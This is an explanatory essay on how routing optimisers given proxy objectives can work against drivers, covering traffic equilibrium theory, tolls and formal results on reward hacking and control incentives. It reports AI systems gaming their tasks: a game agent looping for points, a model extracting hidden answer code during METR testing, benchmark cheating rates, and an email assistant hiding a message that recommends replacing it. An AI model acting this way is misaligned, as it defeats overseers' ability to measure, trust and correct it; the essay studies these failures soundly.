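# Proxy objectives in deployed optimisers: when a routing system works against its drivers' choices

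## What a routing optimiser is told to do

A routing system is software that affects which roads vehicles take and when. Examples include navigation apps, delivery firms' dispatch programs, traffic signals that respond to the flow of traffic, and the planners inside automated vehicles. Many of these systems are optimisers, which search for the actions that give the best value of a stated number, such as travel time, fuel use or delay. That number depends on drivers' decisions as well as on the roads and the weather. A routing system can therefore improve its score by giving drivers better routes or by changing, blocking or overruling their choices.

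Suppose a city puts one central system in charge of its traffic and tells it to minimise routing inefficiency, the gap between the total time people spend travelling when each driver picks a route alone and the lowest total that the same trips could take. The system runs the signals and the ramp meters (traffic lights on motorway entrances that limit how many cars may join), sends directions to every car, and can close a street to particular vehicles. A mother stops for two minutes in a narrow street to collect her child, with ten cars behind her, which adds 22 minutes to total travel time. Another driver detours past a pharmacy. A commuter ignores the directions because last week they sent him into a jam. All three increase the measured inefficiency. The objective counts travel time but not the value of collecting a child or buying medicine, so the system would probably score best by closing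 the narrow street to the mother, timing the lights so that the trip to the pharmacy takes too long to be worth it, and barring the commuter from the motorway until he follows directions.

This city is an invented illustration. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, gives a milder hypothetical, in which a traffic system is rewarded for satisfying its users. It can do this by giving useful directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

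A closer relative exists as a worked-out design, though only in simulation. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing*, describe a "social planner" that assigns each vehicle a route chosen for the good of the whole network. At every junction the planner checks whether the driver has followed the route, and it deducts tokens from the digital wallet of a driver who has not. The model gives the probability that a driver complies as

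P = e^(−J_ref) / (e^(−J_ref) + e^(−J_self))

where J_ref is the cost of the assigned route and J_self is the cost of the driver's preferred route with the penalties added. If the preferred route is cheaper by one unit, the driver complies about 27% of the time. Penalties worth one unit bring that to 50%, and the designers' target of 90% takes penalties worth about 3.2. A controller adjusts the deduction at each junction to push compliance towards the target.

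On a simulated map of part of Boston, with 37 junctions and 1,000 trips, compliance rose from zero to about 90% within five decision points, and average travel time fell by 23.3%, from 1,342.9 seconds to 1,029.1. Some of that gain may have little to do with compliance, since drivers in the comparison run chose their routes by travel times on empty roads and didn't know about jams ahead. For people who keep refusing until their wallets are empty, Li and colleagues suggest real fines, removal from the system, or restricted access to public infrastructure such as highways. If some drivers never comply, the planner sets a higher compliance target for everyone else.

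The designers built the compliance target into this system. Their work makes it plausible that engineers who treat refusal as something to reduce will soon turn to penalties and exclusion, but it is not evidence that an optimiser with an ordinary travel-time objective would start coercing drivers on its own.

### Objective, actions, model and search

An optimiser's designers give it an objective, which is the number to improve, and a set of available actions, such as suggesting a turn or holding a light at red. They also give it a model of the world, which predicts how each action will change that number, and a search procedure, which compares the predictions and picks the best. *When Accidents Become Design Choices*, an essay on navigation systems and "rat-running" (through traffic on residential streets), describes a route planner, in simplified form, as a search algorithm with a start,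 a destination and a cost for every path. If the cost counts only minutes, the planner will choose a nine-minute route along a residential street over a ten-minute route along a main road, even if residents object.

Some optimisers do most of their searching in advance. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. The designers choose the reward and the training environment but do not write the policy, and they may learn what it contains only by watching the agent act.

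The delicate part of a routing system's world model is the human model, its assumption about how people will act. According to *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025), common approaches to traffic assignment frequently assume that drivers comply perfectly or behave in some simplified way. The paper's method instead learns from data how drivers respond to different recommendations, then picks those whose expected result is closest to the best pattern for the network. *Pricing is All You Need to Improve Traffic Routing* (2025) addresses the same problem, that drivers who disregard guidance can undermine it and even destabilise traffic, by setting tolls that make drivers follow the guidance. An engineer who finds a gap between the model and drivers' behaviour can therefore change either one. Both improve the score, and an objective that counts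 only travel time gives no reason to prefer one over the other, except that the toll may well shift more traffic.

The designers' true objective is everything they want from the system, including what they did not write down, such as that parents can collect children and that ambulances get through. The proxy objective is the measurable number they give the optimiser instead. Designers use proxies because they cannot list everything they want. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh recalled getting stuck behind self-driving cars that had stalled in the street. Their programmers had told them to avoid contact with moving objects, and they had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

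A proxy is "unhackable" if no change of policy that raises it ever lowers the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (rules that may pick actions at random with fixed probabilities), a proxy and a true objective can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a goal. For any other pair, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective, but a particular system may never make that change, so a proxy can still work in practice. The paper also shows that when the set of policies is finite, there are unhackable pairs in which neither is constant, so the policies available to an optimiser matter as well as the objective its designers gave it.

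Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. When a trained agent does this, researchers call it reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from a simpler failure, the negative side effect, in which the objective leaves out part of the world and so expresses indifference to it. Both could happen in the imagined city. If the system closes the narrow street, travel time really does fall, but a parent whom the measure leaves out is harmed, which is a side effect. If it keeps cars off the motorway because only cars already on the motorway count towards the total, the number improves but the traffic does not, which is gaming. A simulated car that learned to stop on an on-ramp is a published example of gaming.

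A routing system can work against its drivers without being hostile to them. Saying that it "treats drivers as an obstacle" means that its best-scoring actions would also make sense if drivers were roadworks. Amodei and colleagues write that a flaw in the reward is, from the agent's point of view, "not a bug, but simply how the environment works", though the argument does not require the agent to have a point of view. The program ranks actions by a number, and actions that override people rank high when people's choices make the number worse. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as it should.

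### Four ways of acting on drivers

How much damage a bad objective can do depends on how much control the system has over drivers. Advice is the weakest form of control. A navigation app proposes a route, and the driver can ignore it without penalty. Assignment is stronger. Dispatch software gives a courier a sequence of stops as an instruction from the employer, and a courier who departs from it may have to justify doing so. Li and colleagues' planner also belongs in this category, except when it bars a driver from the highway. Gates are stronger still. A ramp meter or traffic signal holds the car where it is, and the driver can only wait, break the law or go somewhere else. Under direct control, as in an automated fleet, software drives the vehicle, and the people inside may have no say over the route.

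Amodei and colleagues argue that systems that only make recommendations can typically do limited harm, while systems with direct control can cause harm that people may not be able to correct or oversee. This is a good first rule for roads. An app that recommends a bad route delays its user by a few minutes, but a gate that closes by mistake stops everyone who arrives at it.

The rule needs a qualification, because a system that only gives advice can still affect a lot of traffic. Nick Reed, who runs the consultancy Reed Mobility, wrote in an August 2025 column that drivers can over-trust navigation guidance and follow it even when it looks dubious. The apps serve their own users, so their routes may push traffic onto residential streets not designed for it. City systems, which manage the whole network, then struggle because flows shift whenever the apps reroute people. Reed describes them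 as "constantly chasing a moving target". The app and the city system have different objectives but influence the same drivers, the app through advice and the city largely through gates, so each has to treat the other's effects as part of the traffic.

Direct control would remove the disobedient driver from the problem, but it would not necessarily make traffic efficient. Vice's *New AI Algorithm Beats Even the World's Worst Traffic* presents the promise of driverless cars as a chance to "push humans and their tendencies out of the loop". In *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues ran experiments in which automated vehicles simultaneously used reinforcement learning to choose routes on roads they shared with human drivers. With standard algorithms, the vehicles' policies often failed to settle on an optimal solution, or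 needed very long training to do so. The researchers warn that if automated vehicles learn in this way, a larger share of them may make the network as a whole perform worse.

### Specification gaming outside traffic

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of a proxy going wrong, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Its trainers wanted it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the trainers assumed that points would track progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. According to the post, designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because it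 is often infeasible to capture exactly what they want.

In the same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed reward hacking among five research problems and named several of its sources. One is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once someone optimises hard for the measure. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded according to how much bleach it uses can pour the bleach down the drain. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases. In one, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

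These earlier examples came from laboratories and involved small agents. The agents of 2025 and 2026 are language models that use software tools over many steps, and they game their tasks often enough to make measurements of their abilities unreliable. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR scored the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it scored them as successes. When METR excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR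 considers none of these estimates robust.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures agents' tendency to cheat. Each test environment contains an assignment that implies honest work, a clue that leads to a forbidden shortcut, and a definition of what counts as cheating. For example, an agent might have to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, while a file with the coordinates is accessible. Across ten categories of task, nine current agents had overall cheating rates from 11.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 77.9% (Grok 4.7). Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work could lower the rates substantially but did not reliably prevent cheating, and one model cheated more after the request for its own work. The environments deliberately tempt the agents, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday use.

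Training appears to be part of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the later model in each pair gamed its instructions 32% to 170% more often. More training does not necessarily correct this. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes experiments in small text-based worlds where the agent receives a visible reward and the experimenters keep a hidden one for safe behaviour. Reinforcement learning tended to reinforce whatever strategy earned reward early, so the agent settled on it before finding the safe one.

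Most of this gaming exploits files and test code, which have little to do with roads. Two of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built are closer to routing, because the model's score depends on a person's decision. In one, a customer-service model is told to send every customer a link for rating its work, and it games the rating if it sends the link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones. In the other, an email assistant sorts messages into those its user should read and those the user can ignore, and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. The assistant games its task by marking that message as one to ignore, so the user never gets to decide whether to replace it.

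## Traffic theory: why inefficiency is defined by drivers' choices

Routing inefficiency compares two ways of spreading the same trips over the same roads. The comparison goes back to Wardrop's 1952 paper *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, which considered two criteria for how traffic might divide among several routes between the same two places. In the user equilibrium, all the routes in use take equally long and any unused route would take longer, so no driver can save time by changing route alone. The other criterion, which researchers now call the system optimum, makes the average journey time as short as possible. Wardrop thought that traffic would probably settle into the equilibrium, but he called the optimum more efficient because it minimises the vehicle-hours spent on the journey.

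A two-road example, usually credited to the economist Arthur Pigou, shows why the two patterns differ. The wide road takes one hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road's travel time in hours equals the share of drivers using it, so it takes half an hour when half of them do and an hour when all of them do. As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow one is quicker, and that person would save time by switching. At equilibrium, therefore, everyone uses the narrow road and takes an hour.

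If a share x takes the narrow road and the rest take the wide one, the average time in hours is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

This average is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The routing inefficiency is a quarter of an hour per driver, and the price of anarchy, the ratio of the two averages, is 4/3. No driver's trip gets longer, since those on the wide road still take an hour. But drivers on the narrow road take only half an hour, and any one driver on the wide road could cut the trip to about that by switching, so something has to keep the drivers on the wide road there.

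### Braess's paradox

Drivers' choices can also make a new road slow everyone down, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968. In Futility Closet's *Braess’ Paradox* (2016), 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on that road. The roads from Start to B and from A to End each take 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

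Planners then add a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The road from Start to A is now a better choice than the road from Start to B, because it takes at most 40 minutes even with every car on it. For the same reason, the road from B to End is now a better choice than the road from A to End. Every driver therefore uses the route through A, the link and B, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver goes back to an old route, because doing so alone would take 85 minutes, as HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows.

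With the link open, the system optimum is an average of 64.7 minutes, slightly better than the original 65. It sends 500 drivers over the link, who arrive in 45 minutes, and splits the other 3,500 between the old routes, where they take 67.5 minutes. An optimiser that minimises total travel time would therefore limit the link to 500 drivers. Closing the link would add 19 seconds to the average but give every driver the same 65-minute trip.

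*The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) stresses that the paradox occurs only where users choose their routes independently. Better information might make it less common. In *Reducing urban traffic congestion due to localized routing decisions*, Li, Saad and Lokhov (2020) simulated cities whose drivers could see congestion only on the next stretch of road, then added links near the centre. Most of the new links made traffic worse, though a few improved it by as much as 20%. They suspect that drivers with a wider view would learn to avoid the crowded shortcuts.

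### How large the gap can be

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that Pigou's 4/3 is the worst possible ratio when travel time on every road rises linearly with traffic. The theorem also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and takes the quickest route available, and that every trip takes place.

In the proof, each road takes ax + b minutes when x cars use it. Removing half the cars from every route at equilibrium leaves the best possible pattern for half the demand, and its total time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. If x cars used a road at equilibrium, one more car now adds 2a(x/2) + b minutes to the system, which equals ax + b, the time a driver spent on that road at equilibrium. Restoring the missing half of the demand, by whatever routes, therefore adds at least half of the equilibrium total. The best pattern for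 the full demand thus takes at least three quarters of the equilibrium time.

Real roads flow freely up to a point and then clog, which engineers often model with a formula in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. For that formula, Roughgarden and Tardos's general bound on the ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time is about 2.15. If delays can rise arbitrarily steeply, the ratio has no upper bound. If every road's travel time is strictly proportional to its traffic, the equilibrium produced by drivers' free choices is already optimal.

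These are worst cases, and the gaps computed for real road networks are much smaller. *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (Jahn, Möhring and colleagues, 2002) compares the equilibrium with the optimum on seven networks, including Winnipeg, Chicago and several parts of Berlin. Travel took about 2% to 15% longer at the equilibrium.

### Ways of closing it

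With roads and trips fixed, total travel time depends only on how many cars take each road. The gap in total travel time between the equilibrium and the optimum therefore comes entirely from route choice, whether drivers choose for themselves or let an app pick the fastest route for them. An optimiser can close this gap only by changing those choices. It can do so without coercing anyone, but the available methods differ greatly in how much they let the driver decide.

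A toll leaves the route open to any driver willing to pay. Suppose half the drivers use Pigou's narrow road, which then takes half an hour, and the toll is worth another half hour of their time. The drive and the toll together equal the hour on the wide road, so nobody gains by switching. But people pay tolls in money. If the toll is £5, the narrow road is worth taking only for drivers who value an hour at more than £10. A poorer driver in the same hurry, who would pay less to save the same time, takes the wide road.

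Closing a road removes an option for every driver. In Braess's network, closing the link cuts each driver's travel time from 80 minutes back to 65, so everyone gains except those whose destination was on the link. Closing Pigou's narrow road would save no time, because everyone would spend an hour on the wide road instead. It would still reduce the routing inefficiency to zero, because with one road left the equilibrium and the optimum are the same. An optimiser scored on the gap between the two, recalculated for whichever roads are still open, would get a perfect score for this closure, while one scored on total travel time would get no credit for it.

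The city could also slow a road instead of closing it. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that deliberately adding delay to some roads can bring the worst-case ratio below 4/3, even counting the added delay. Drivers can still choose their route, but the city has made some roads slower than they need to be.

Drivers can ignore advice, and anyone the app sends to the wide road saves about half an hour by ignoring it. The system therefore has to rely on goodwill, offer a reward or hide the difference in travel times. Li, Saad and Lokhov simulated centrally optimised advice on the main roads of Birmingham and on artificial networks. They measured how long before the end of a fixed period drivers arrived, and advice improved this by at most 7% to 14%, depending on the network and the load. They assumed that guided drivers follow the advice, so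 the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Route advice that serves each user separately can make traffic worse. Storch, Schröder and Timme (2020), in *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support*, modelled commuters, some of whom used an app that pooled its users' travel times while the rest relied on memory. The two groups could end up on different routes, using the streets less efficiently and increasing overall travel time.

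Under command, the system assigns half the drivers to the wide road and gives them no choice. If everyone obeys, this reaches the optimum exactly, and the system needs no information about why people are travelling. That is convenient for the designer, but unlike tolls and advice, command doesn't let drivers act on reasons the system has no information about.

### What total travel time leaves out

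Tolls, advice and orders can all produce the same traffic and therefore the same total travel time. The total is also the same whether the 500 drivers on Braess's link are a different group each morning or always the same people, and whether those on the slower routes volunteered or had no say. A minute's delay on the way to a hospital appointment counts as much as one on the way to a shop. A route that takes 20 minutes on three days out of four and an hour on the fourth has the same average as one that always takes 30 minutes, but a commuter with a fixed starting time is unlikely to consider them equal. Wardrop conceded that the state of the road and the comfort of the drive would also influence drivers, but he set both aside because they were difficult to allow for. Replacing travel time with another total, such as the fuel that some navigation apps now minimise, does not solve these problems.

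The theory also treats a trip as only a start, an end and a path between them. In the imagined city, the detour past the pharmacy counts as a bad path unless someone enters the pharmacy as a destination. The mother in the narrow street isn't choosing a route, so the model can represent her only by making the street slower. The result that the whole gap comes from drivers' choices holds for choices of route, but it doesn't show that every human act that slows traffic is an inefficiency in the same sense.

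Roughgarden and Tardos assume fixed demand and compare only routing patterns that carry all the traffic, so nobody can lower the total travel time by staying at home. If a city uses the same objective in a live system without that condition, the system can reduce travel time by cancelling trips.

### Tolls and capped detours

Traffic theorists have known about some of these problems for decades and have partial remedies, the oldest of which is the marginal-cost toll. When x cars use a road and each takes t(x) minutes, one more car spends t(x) minutes itself and slows the others by x · t′(x) minutes in total, where t′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. At equilibrium, drivers consider only their own travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos restate a result from the 1950s that, under mild conditions on the delay curves, the system optimum is exactly the equilibrium that would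 arise if drivers also took into account the delay they impose on others. A toll equal to x · t′(x) charges them for that delay. The city doesn't have to assign routes or know why drivers choose them.

Whether drivers benefit from tolls depends on what happens to the money. In Pigou's example the toll is worth half an hour, so neither the drivers who pay it nor those who take the wide road are better off than before. The city keeps the entire gain, a quarter of an hour per driver, until it gives the money back. In Braess's network, marginal-cost tolls worth 22.5 minutes on each of the two roads that congest raise every driver's combined travel time and tolls from 80 minutes to 90. A single toll worth 22.5 minutes on the link produces the same traffic, and therefore the same total travel time, but leaves every driver with a combined total of 67.5 minutes.

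Jahn and colleagues address the unfairness of the optimum. They reason that a guidance system can only recommend routes, and that few drivers will accept a much longer one for the sake of strangers. They therefore minimise total travel time using only routes that are not much longer than the shortest one for the same trip. To apply this cap, they must measure route lengths by travel times fixed in advance. When they used travel times on empty roads in Neukölln, a district of Berlin, any cap tighter than 40% gave worse traffic than the equilibrium, because it left too few alternative routes. Travel times at equilibrium worked much better. The equilibrium then always satisfies the cap, so the best traffic pattern under the cap can't be worse. *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* (Schulz, 2006) later supported this choice with a theoretical analysis.

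In Neukölln, total travel time, in the model's units, was 2,903 at equilibrium and 2,653 at the optimum. With a cap of 2% it was 2,732, about two thirds of the possible saving. The share of drivers who took over 10% longer than the fastest driver on the same trip was 15.3% at the optimum and 4.5% under the cap. Differences in travel time can exceed 2% under the cap because it limits a route's length at equilibrium, not the time the route takes after the system has redirected drivers. One driver in a hundred still took over 30% longer than the fastest driver on the same trip. These figures assume that every driver uses the system and follows its recommendations.

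### Partial regard for others in five cities

A cap limits the burden the system may place on each driver. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, instead varied how much weight drivers give to the delay they cause others. They estimated morning trips from mobile phone records and modelled each driver as minimising the total of t(x) + λ · x · t′(x) over the roads on their route. At λ = 0, drivers consider only their own time, which produces the user equilibrium. At λ = 1, they also count all the delay they cause others, which produces the system optimum.

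| City | Average trip at equilibrium (min) | At the optimum (min) | Share of congestion delay due to route choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 34.7 | 32.1 | 18% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 33.6 | 31.0 | 21% |
| Boston | 27.5 | 26.2 | 16% |
| Lisbon | 30.4 | 28.3 | 27% |
| Porto | 19.3 | 18.2 | 28% |

Even if all drivers chose routes for the common good, they would therefore still lose most of the time they now lose to congestion. But drivers can achieve much of the possible saving by giving others only some weight. In a toy network of 100 drivers, a weight of 0.1 on others achieved about 40% of the possible saving, and a weight of 0.5 achieved all of it. In the five cities, too, modest weights achieved a significant part of the saving, with a narrower spread of gains and losses. For one trip from Union Square in San Francisco to the airport, the selfish route took 20 minutes, a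 route with a small weight on others took 22, and the fully public-spirited route took 25.

More drivers gained than lost, and tens of thousands of vehicles saved ten minutes. However, Çolak and colleagues expect that most people wouldn't notice their saving, because it would be smaller than the ordinary variation from weather and traffic lights. The estimates also rest on a model that overstated travel times compared with an online map provider, perhaps because real drivers are not at a pure equilibrium. If so, some of the estimated saving may not be achievable.

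The calculation assumes the weight and doesn't address how a city would persuade people to adopt it. Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016) judged such a scheme unlikely to arrive soon, because it needs coordination and willing drivers, but said it could suit a centrally routed fleet of autonomous cars. Google has since tried rerouting real drivers in ten cities. An optimiser that doesn't have to carry every trip might save more time by removing some. In Çolak and colleagues' calculation, full regard for others shortened the average trip by 5% to 8%, but they cite earlier work in which removing a well-chosen 1% of trips cut travel times by 18%.

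## Theory of optimisers: when changing people's choices raises the score

Cancelling trips lowers total travel time because the total doesn't count the value of making a trip. Designers could add that value, but the objective would still leave out other things, such as the chance to stop on the way or refuse a route. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied when such omissions do harm, using a mathematical model of a person who gives a machine an incomplete objective.

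### Why omitted attributes fall

In the model, L numbers describe the state of the world. Each measures an attribute that the person cares about, has a minimum, and is always better when higher. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so the machine cannot raise all of them indefinitely. The person gives the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The machine then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

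If this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

In an invented example, the lights at a crossing have 60 seconds of green to share between cars and pedestrians. Each group's benefit is the square root of its seconds, so extra seconds matter less to a group that already has many. The city wants a high total benefit, but it tells the system to maximise a proxy, the cars' benefit. Cars start with 15 seconds and pedestrians with 45, which gives a total of 10.6. As the system shifts time to the cars, the total rises to 11.0 at an even split, falls back to 10.6 when cars have 45 seconds, and ends at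 7.7 when they have all 60. An engineer who checked only the early weeks would see both the proxy and the true objective improve.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when an incomplete proxy can leave the person arbitrarily badly off. For every level of benefit u, the possible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one missing attribute must also be able to fall very far. The missing attribute at the crossing can't, because pedestrians cannot have less than zero seconds. If the city guarantees them 10 seconds, the total ends at 10.2 instead of 7.7.

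The result applies to roads only where the attribute missing from the objective competes with the one it counts and the system can change both. The mother who stops in the narrow street delays the cars behind her, so her stop competes with travel time. But a system that can only advise her to move on cannot reduce her chance to stop to its minimum.

One remedy is to make the machine hold all the missing attributes constant, so that any gain on a suitably built proxy is a gain for the person. The designers would then have to protect many attributes they never specified. Another remedy is to replace the proxy regularly. At the crossing, the city would favour cars until an extra second was worth more to pedestrians, then favour pedestrians. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can keep improving outcomes if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for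 people to react. If it may waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. The machine must also not obstruct people who try to change its objective.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares incomplete objectives with incomplete contracts and treats the gaps as fundamental, not merely a result of poor engineering. People fill gaps in their instructions with shared norms. A courier told only to be fast still knows not to park across the exit of a fire station. An optimiser lacks this knowledge unless its designers find a way to build it in. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, doubts that designers could specify all these norms in advance. The concept of the jaywalker appeared only after cars changed how roads worked, and he expects self-driving cars to generate new activities that nobody can fully anticipate.

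### Proxies that no policy can game

The unhackable proxies introduced earlier meet a stricter standard. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) find that, except when an objective is constant, a proxy is unhackable under all stochastic policies only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true objective, which makes it hardly a simplification.

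The proof relies on an agent's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The proxy and the true objective are two sets of weights. Unless the two sets produce the same ranking, some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. An agent that can choose any probabilities for its actions can make that shift.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that no plan that scores higher on it is worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter.

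Even the safer proxy can be hacked if the robot can act at random. Suppose it can clean the attic with a probability of one half and do nothing otherwise. That plan scores 0.5 on the proxy, while cleaning the kitchen for certain scores zero, but the owner values the first plan at 0.5 and the second at 1. A routing system that picks one of a few fixed signal plans is like a robot that can't randomise, while one that can send any percentage of drivers down a street is closer to a robot that can. Even with a fixed list of plans, designers can recognise an unhackable proxy only if they know how the true objective ranks those plans.

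This standard is a very strict test for real systems, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call it clearly too restrictive, and count a proxy as hacked only if optimising it gives a worse true result than some baseline policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this looser definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that the proxies it repairs are not hackable in that sense. For a city, the looser test is probably more useful, because it shows whether traffic management would be worse than before.

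### An incentive to influence drivers

These theorems show that a proxy can go wrong, but not which part of the world an optimiser will use to raise it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find out. Such a diagram shows the optimiser's decision, its score and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

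An optimiser has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X makes a difference to its score. Formally, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the score and U(X_d) is the score if X alone responds as though the optimiser had made decision d. Both averages take into account what the optimiser knows when it decides. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score.

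For a navigation app scored on travel time, the diagram contains this chain:

advice → driver's choice → traffic flow → travel time

In the diagram, the driver's choice and traffic flow both lie on a path from the app's advice to travel time, so the app can have an instrumental control incentive over each. Rain also affects travel time, but advice doesn't affect rain, so the app has no such incentive there, even if controlling rain would be useful.

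This finding is weaker than it may sound. In this chain, advice can shorten travel times only by changing what drivers do, so any useful navigation app has the incentive, whether it truthfully reports a faster road or invents a traffic jam. The diagram also shows only that an incentive is possible. If two roads always take equally long, for instance, the app gains nothing by moving a driver from one to the other. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare how strong incentives are and requires designers to know which variables affect which.

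Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, which affect clicks, so the system may increase its reward by making opinions more predictable. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system can then still increase its reward by choosing posts the user already likes, but not by changing the user's opinions.

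### From influencing a choice to removing it

An optimiser with an incentive to influence drivers will take away their choices only if it has an action that does so, such as closing a street, and that action scores better than the alternatives. Suppose closing a side street for an hour saves main-road traffic 300 minutes in total, because cars no longer slow down to turn. The closure also sends 40 residents on five-minute detours, which adds 200 minutes. A system that minimises total travel time closes the street, because the total falls by 100 minutes. With 80 residents, the detours would add 400 minutes, so the system would leave the street open.

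If the objective covers only the main road, the residents' detours don't count and the system closes the street in both cases. An app that can only give advice can't close it in either case. Designers could also penalise the system 150 minutes for every closure, which would keep the street open for the 40 residents. But the system would still close the street if the time saved were large enough to outweigh the penalty.

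Removing a choice can also lower the score. A driver who sees a lorry blocking the assigned road can turn off before joining the queue. If the system has barred that turn, the trip takes longer and the score falls. An accurate optimiser will therefore leave drivers some freedom where they have information it lacks, but only as far as this improves the score.

A system's actions may restrict people even if it did not choose them for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention, which concerns the reasons it chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control of a variable. A system might choose a signal plan because it speeds up the main road, and the plan might also make the detour past the pharmacy too slow to be worth it. The driver loses the choice whether or not the system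 chose the plan to deter the detour, but a designer who wants to prevent this needs to know whether it did, because removing an incentive to deter the driver would not change a plan chosen to speed up the main road.

Designers can also create an incentive by rewarding a means to their goal. Compliance helps to reduce travel time, so they might add a small bonus for it. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its real goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives an average reward of M/20 for staying in an intermediate state, the agent earns more by staying there and never reaching the goal. The example depends on the long wait, so a routing system that is rewarded for its real goal every minute would be less vulnerable. A system with a compliance bonus could still gain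 by issuing instructions that drivers would have followed anyway.

Some also argue more broadly that most goals give an agent reasons to acquire control. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most rewards. They add that nobody has rigorously shown that this tendency makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic.

### How people's reactions undermine the human model

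So far, this section has assumed that the optimiser knows how drivers will react. In practice it relies on a human model, which usually describes how people behaved under earlier conditions. This is risky because a relationship measured under one policy can fail under another, as the economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976. Economists now call this the Lucas critique. For example, past data suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But that pattern depended partly on workers and firms not expecting the inflation. If a government deliberately relied on the pattern, workers and firms would come to expect higher prices and set wages accordingly, and the extra jobs would disappear.

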